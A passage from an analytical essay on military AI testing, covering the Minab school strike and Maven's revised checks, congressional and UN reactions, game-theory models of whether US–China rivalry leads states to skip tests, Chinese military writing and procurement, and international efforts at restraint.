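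Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Central Command added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

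The new AI checks could help because software can compare thousands of entries with recent images and public maps, tedious work that nobody finished before the war. Commanders could still ignore the results, as they reportedly ignored the earlier alerts. Maven also cannot correct the official database, so an error may return the next time someone draws up a list. The military could test the new checks by planting outdated entries in an exercise.

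The strike made some outsiders more cautious. A Ukrainian drone developer said it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). There is no comparable public evidence about the officers who use Maven, and they may have no choice about using it.

### Congress and the United Nations

Most of the pressure from Congress came from Democrats. The 25 senators wrote on 13 July to demand the full investigation, an unclassified version, a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike, all within a week. Eleven days later, Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what happens after they do. These questions are useful whatever Maven's role was, because the 2019 analyst noticed the problem and the correction still had no effect. Representative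 Jason Crow was still asking for a release date in October. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed an impeachment resolution against Hegseth that mentions the strike.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern, although commanders had apparently had weeks to authenticate this target. Requiring a person to approve every strike would have changed nothing, but the school might have been saved if someone had been required to check every building against a recent image.

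The law of war already imposes a similar duty on those who plan an attack, who must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security largely agrees, because the building was a fixed site and its civilian use was visible in ordinary satellite images.

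Whether the strike was a war crime is more contested. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that it was. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and judged that leaving the old entry uncorrected was worse than negligence. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. Just Security, working from the early findings, thought that a war-crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed because it would have to prove intent, and that a court martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic. The bypassed alerts strengthen the case for dereliction, but a warning that data are old does not prove that anyone knew the building was a school.

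## Does rivalry between the United States and China lead to untested systems being fielded?

The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike were hurrying to start a war with Iran. Many officials and researchers expect the rivalry between the United States and China to cause similar haste, over years rather than hours. They argue that each country fears falling behind in military AI and therefore fields systems before testing them properly.

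Rivalry leads to untested systems being fielded only if a state tests less than it would have without the rival. Finding a rivalry and a badly tested system in the same country does not prove that one caused the other. A programme that skips tests because its money is about to run out, for example, might have skipped them even without a rivalry with China. Fielding a system quickly isn't evidence on its own either, since a state can respond to a rival by hiring more testers and finishing the same tests sooner.

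### Superiority, accidents and arms races

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, accepted that the US military has good reasons to seek technological superiority. But he argued that superiority is not the same as security, because it can deter attacks but not accidents. He expected accidents, sabotage and unplanned behaviour because new military technologies are complex and opaque and interact with one another. He also warned that rivals soon copy the technology, probably with lower safety standards and budgets, and that their accidents can harm the country that invented it.

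Most of this would be true even if the United States tested as thoroughly as ever. Danzig recommended planning for accidents, designing systems whose failures do less harm, and working with opponents on reporting systems and shared controls, but he did not conclude that the military should hold back. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the Pentagon needed "to get out of bed" on AI. The two positions are compatible because a department can be slow to adopt useful software and careless about testing what it does adopt.

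In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021), also of CNAS, objects to the phrase "arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which covers only rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with the usual 4 or 5. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

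That figure is old, and it measures the size of AI spending rather than its growth. Doubling AI spending in a single year would have increased the Pentagon's whole budget by only 0.7 per cent. Wallace's definition suits battleships, which cost so much that a race to build them shows up in the national accounts, but two states could race to field software without meeting that definition.

Scharre agrees that the competition may still make systems less safe. He describes it as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". A state worried about this might automate more than it would like and cut its tests short. Military leaders are used to accidents, which caused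 nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020, so an error-prone program may alarm them less than it would an airline.

However, Scharre's clearest example of skipped tests involves no rival. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, planned 103 tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift as the aircraft descends, but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager explained that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests.

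### When it pays to skip the tests

A small game shows how a rival could change the decision. Compare fielding a system now with testing it first and fielding it later. If the system works, fielding now gains 4, the value of the head start. If it fails, fielding now loses 6. With a probability p that it works, the expected value of skipping the tests is

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6.

This is −1 when p is 0.5 and +2 when p is 0.8. The break-even point is 0.6, so skipping the tests is worthwhile only when p is above that.

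Rivalry is said to lead states to field untested systems, and it can do so by making a head start more valuable. Suppose that without a rival, fielding early would gain only 1. The break-even chance of success would then be 6/7, or about 0.86. A state with an 80 per cent chance of success would lose 0.4 on average by skipping the tests, so it would test first. If a rival raises the value of the head start to 4, the same state skips the tests, although it knows nothing new about the system.

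Now suppose two states face the choice, each with a p of 0.8, and each loses whatever the other gains from a head start. The table shows the first state's expected result.

| | Rival tests first | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| First state tests | 0 | −3.2 |
| First state skips tests | +2.0 | −1.2 |

Skipping the tests raises a state's payoff by 2, whatever the rival does. If both states skip them, neither gets a head start on average, both suffer failures, and each gets −1.2 instead of the 0 it would have got if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever p is above 0.6 but below 1.

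Leaders who overestimate reliability can create a needless race. Suppose they believe p is 0.8 when it is really 0.5. They expect to gain 2 by fielding early but lose 1 on average. If both states make this mistake, each ends up with −3. With the correct figure, each would have tested first even if it knew the other would not. A smaller error may do no harm, since a leader who believes p is 0.9 when it is really 0.8 makes the same choice as one who knows the correct figure. But the only good way to learn p is to test, so a leader tempted to skip the tests usually has to rely on an estimate from people who want to sell or field the system.

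Rivalry may also make failure more damaging, because a strong opponent will exploit it. If both the gain and the loss double, to 8 and 12, the break-even point remains 0.6 and the rival has no effect on testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that lowering safety thresholds to adopt AI faster may itself put the United States at a disadvantage against China. So even in theory, whether fear of a rival reduces testing depends on whether leaders worry more about being late or about failing.

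### A model of how much safety to give up

In the game above, a state either tests or does not. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let competitors choose how much safety to give up. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that their model could apply to other races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

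If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se on average, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. It also adds a risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table shows the results when µ is 1, including two cases in which the teams know more.

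| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and more information about who is ahead can do the same. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. An official who exaggerates a rival's progress makes the lead look smaller, which gives their own side a reason to take more risks. Better information made both states safer in the earlier game, but that information was about whether the system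 works, not about who is ahead.

When µ is high, skill decides the race, so competitors gain little by cutting safety. The Pentagon may often be in this position, since skipping an operational test saves little time if a program must still wait months for network approval.

The model fits military decision-support systems poorly in other ways. It assumes that the race ends when one side wins and that only the winner's system can fail. But an army that fields a targeting tool second can still use it and can learn from the first army's mistakes, and both armies' tools can fail. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on races between states, notes that a long literature links competition to greater risk-taking, but that researchers have not adequately studied when the effect is severe. Rivalry could reduce testing in the ways these models describe, but only evidence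 from the two countries can show whether it has.

### What Chinese military writers say about unreliable AI

Chinese officers and engineers have published many doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote 20 of these, and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

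Much of what they wrote would be familiar to officials in Washington. They described AI systems as fragile, hard to explain and easy to fool with altered inputs, and some doubted that software could distinguish combatants from civilians. They feared that officers would reject recommendations they could not understand, but also that officers would rely too much on the systems, known as automation bias, which they warned could escalate a conflict by accident.

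Other worries are more specific to China. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train models on. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and several authors expected models trained on them to behave differently in war, a problem known as distribution shift. Data from a real war might not help much either, because enemy deception would make it hard to label correctly.

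Several Chinese authors considered their country's testing inadequate. They wanted common standards and shared sets of test data, and complained about the cost of trials. Some argued that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. In 2021 a US national commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would probably field systems that had been tested less rigorously than American ones. The Chinese complaints are consistent with that prediction, but they also suggest that some people in China care whether the systems work.

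Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. One article from Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration. He notes that American experts increasingly fear that China is ahead. If both sides believe they are behind, at least one is mistaken, but both have a reason to hurry.

These articles are limited evidence of what Chinese commanders think. Many authors have no access to secret programmes, and those who do could not write about them. Censorship may have removed some criticism, but engineers seeking research money have a reason to emphasise unsolved problems. Bresnick's search combined terms for AI with "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which probably favoured authors who worry about catastrophic accidents. The other 71 articles did not discuss the obstacles he was studying.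 The worried authors generally still wanted China to develop the technology, because they thought it offered the PLA its best chance of winning a future war.

### What the Chinese military is buying

Purchasing documents show more directly what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to support targeting, track American ships and predict political events. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

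Many of the contracts allowed only three to six months, but these short deadlines are weak evidence of a race because the budgets were mostly small and none of the requests was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was often buying prototypes without expecting most of them to succeed. Buying many cheap prototypes and discarding the bad ones is a sensible way to find out what works, but it becomes dangerous if units start using the prototypes before anyone has tested them properly. The requests do not show whether that happens.

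The same researchers suggest that the PLA may want decision-support systems partly because it does not trust its own officers' judgment. This could lower the standard software has to meet. If leaders think an officer would be right 60 per cent of the time and a program 70 per cent, they may prefer the program, even though neither would reach a threshold of 90 per cent. In an earlier article, *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick warned that the PLA's centralised decision-making might prevent it from using such tools well. Junior officers with little freedom to overrule headquarters may also be slow to report that its software is wrong.

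By 2025 the PLA was also buying tools that used large language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Reuters investigation published by BusinessWorld found DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders that year and Alibaba's in only one. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some pilot projects had begun and that private companies had won most of the contracts. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another request, for a system using DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Both militaries are therefore adapting general-purpose commercial models, which are hard to test.

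The contracts are spread over many suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 1,560 organisations that won at least one of 2,857 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Only 338 won more than one. This fits a military that is trying out many ideas. It also makes common test standards more important, since an officer has no record by which to judge a first-time supplier.

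There is much less evidence about finished systems. China's parade in September 2025 featured underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that the vehicles exist, but not that their software can find a target. Results from exercises would be better evidence, but the PLA does not publish its AI systems' error rates in exercises, and China has no public equivalent of GAO's audits.

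Outsiders therefore do not know how many of these systems Chinese units use, how reliable they are or what tests they had to pass. It is also unclear how much of the hurry is a response to the United States. In 2017 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and related technologies. An officer who rushes to buy a prototype may be responding to the US Navy or trying to please superiors in Beijing.

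### Has rivalry reduced American testing?

American officials often justify speed by pointing to China, and Hegseth called military AI a race in the strategy that set a 30-day target for adopting new models. But the timing makes rivalry a less convincing explanation for the cuts to testing. The Air Force's chief weapons buyer, Will Roper, was already warning of a "digital arms race with China" in 2020. Yet the Pentagon strengthened its rules, adopting ethical principles for AI in 2020, ordering a framework for testing and monitoring AI in 2021, and issuing its testing manual for machine learning in December 2024. Hegseth cut the testing office five months later, after a change of administration.

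The rivalry lasted throughout this period, so it cannot by itself explain why policy reversed in 2025. The rivalry may have seemed more urgent by then, especially after DeepSeek released a surprisingly capable model in January 2025. But Hegseth justified the cut by citing duplication, savings and faster delivery of weapons in general, and Pentagon officials had long complained that testers were slow.

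Talk of a race with China is also weak evidence of motive. Officials who dislike a rule for other reasons, or companies that want a contract, may mention China because it persuades Congress. But officials who sincerely fear China would say the same things, and if they believe waiting is dangerous, they could easily become impatient with testers.

| Case | Most direct pressure | Likely role of rivalry with China |
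|---|---|---|
| V-22 tests skipped before the crash of 2000 | Funding deadline | None apparent |
| Testing office cut in May 2025 | New leaders who wanted savings and faster delivery | Possible but indirect |
| 30-day target of January 2026 | Order to adopt AI faster | Substantial, by Hegseth's own account |
| Unverified targets at the start of the Iran war | The war itself | None apparent |

The 30-day target is the best American evidence for the claim. But the 30 days begin when a company releases a model, and American AI companies release models quickly largely because they compete with one another. If China stopped developing AI, the Pentagon would still receive new models every few months and have to decide how long to test them.

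Poor management can produce unsafe software even when countries are not racing each other. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. One example is the navigation software on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. The paper also warns that an accident at sea is one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. Rivalry may therefore have more effect on the consequences of unsafe software than on whether it is produced.

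Suppliers gain when the Pentagon buys sooner, but they also have reputations to protect, and Anthropic lost its military business over limits that it defended partly on grounds of reliability. The officers who would use the systems seem less affected by rivalry, since in Lushenko's survey a rival's adoption of a technology made no significant difference to their trust in it. If competition with China reduces testing, it probably does so through the budgets and deadlines that policymakers set.

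Rivalry has probably made American leaders more willing to accept untested AI, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason for weaker testing. Auditors could start with the roughly 110 fast-track programmes that GAO counted, and compare those intended for a war with China with others of similar cost and complexity. If the programmes intended for such a war received fewer trials or more waivers, the case that rivalry weakened testing would be much stronger.

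### Attempts at mutual restraint

In the game, each country gets 0 instead of −1.2 if both test, so the two might want an agreement to test. They would struggle to keep it because either can gain 2 by secretly skipping the tests. An agreement lasts only if a country that cheats expects to lose more than 2. If a rival would notice skipped tests one time in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8. Skipped tests would be hard to detect because satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot count the trials a program has passed.

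States have mostly relied on promises without inspections. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Endorsing states promise to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life and to train people to avoid automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

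The two powers have also moved away from even this kind of promise at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. Both supported a modest call to action in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed a further document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but neither the United States nor China signed.

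Direct talks have achieved a little more on the most dangerous question, the control of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Bresnick says the meeting revealed tensions but was still a step in the right direction. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easy to accept, since neither military would gain much by handing that decision to software. A promise to test targeting tools would be harder to agree on because both would have to give up something they want.

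The latest attempt at binding rules concerned autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, met in Geneva in November 2026. More than 100 states had been pushing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. But all 128 parties must agree to any decision.

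In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who criticises the result, describes how the wording changed during the final night. He says a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open.

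Bot Mutiny reported that the treaty talks had collapsed, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised that the discussions would continue. Both descriptions are fair, because states agreed to start drafting rules but not to make them binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Either country can still block a binding version later.

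Even a binding treaty might not have covered decision-support systems such as Maven, which fall outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. States could include them in a treaty, but they would then have to agree on how much a person must check a system's output for human approval to be meaningful.

Some useful measures require less trust between governments. Probasco and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials discuss minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. Scharre recommends that states publish information about how they test, spend visibly on testing, and avoid talk of an arms race that might encourage others to cut corners. The United States has recently done nearly the reverse by cutting its testing office and removing the public links to the office's past reports, so a Chinese planner would now find less evidence that Americans test carefully.

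A state can also weaken the incentive to skip tests by testing faster, which requires no one else's cooperation. In the game, if more funding let testers finish the same work soon enough to reduce the value of the head start from 4 to 1, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of success would do better to wait for the results, whatever the rival did.
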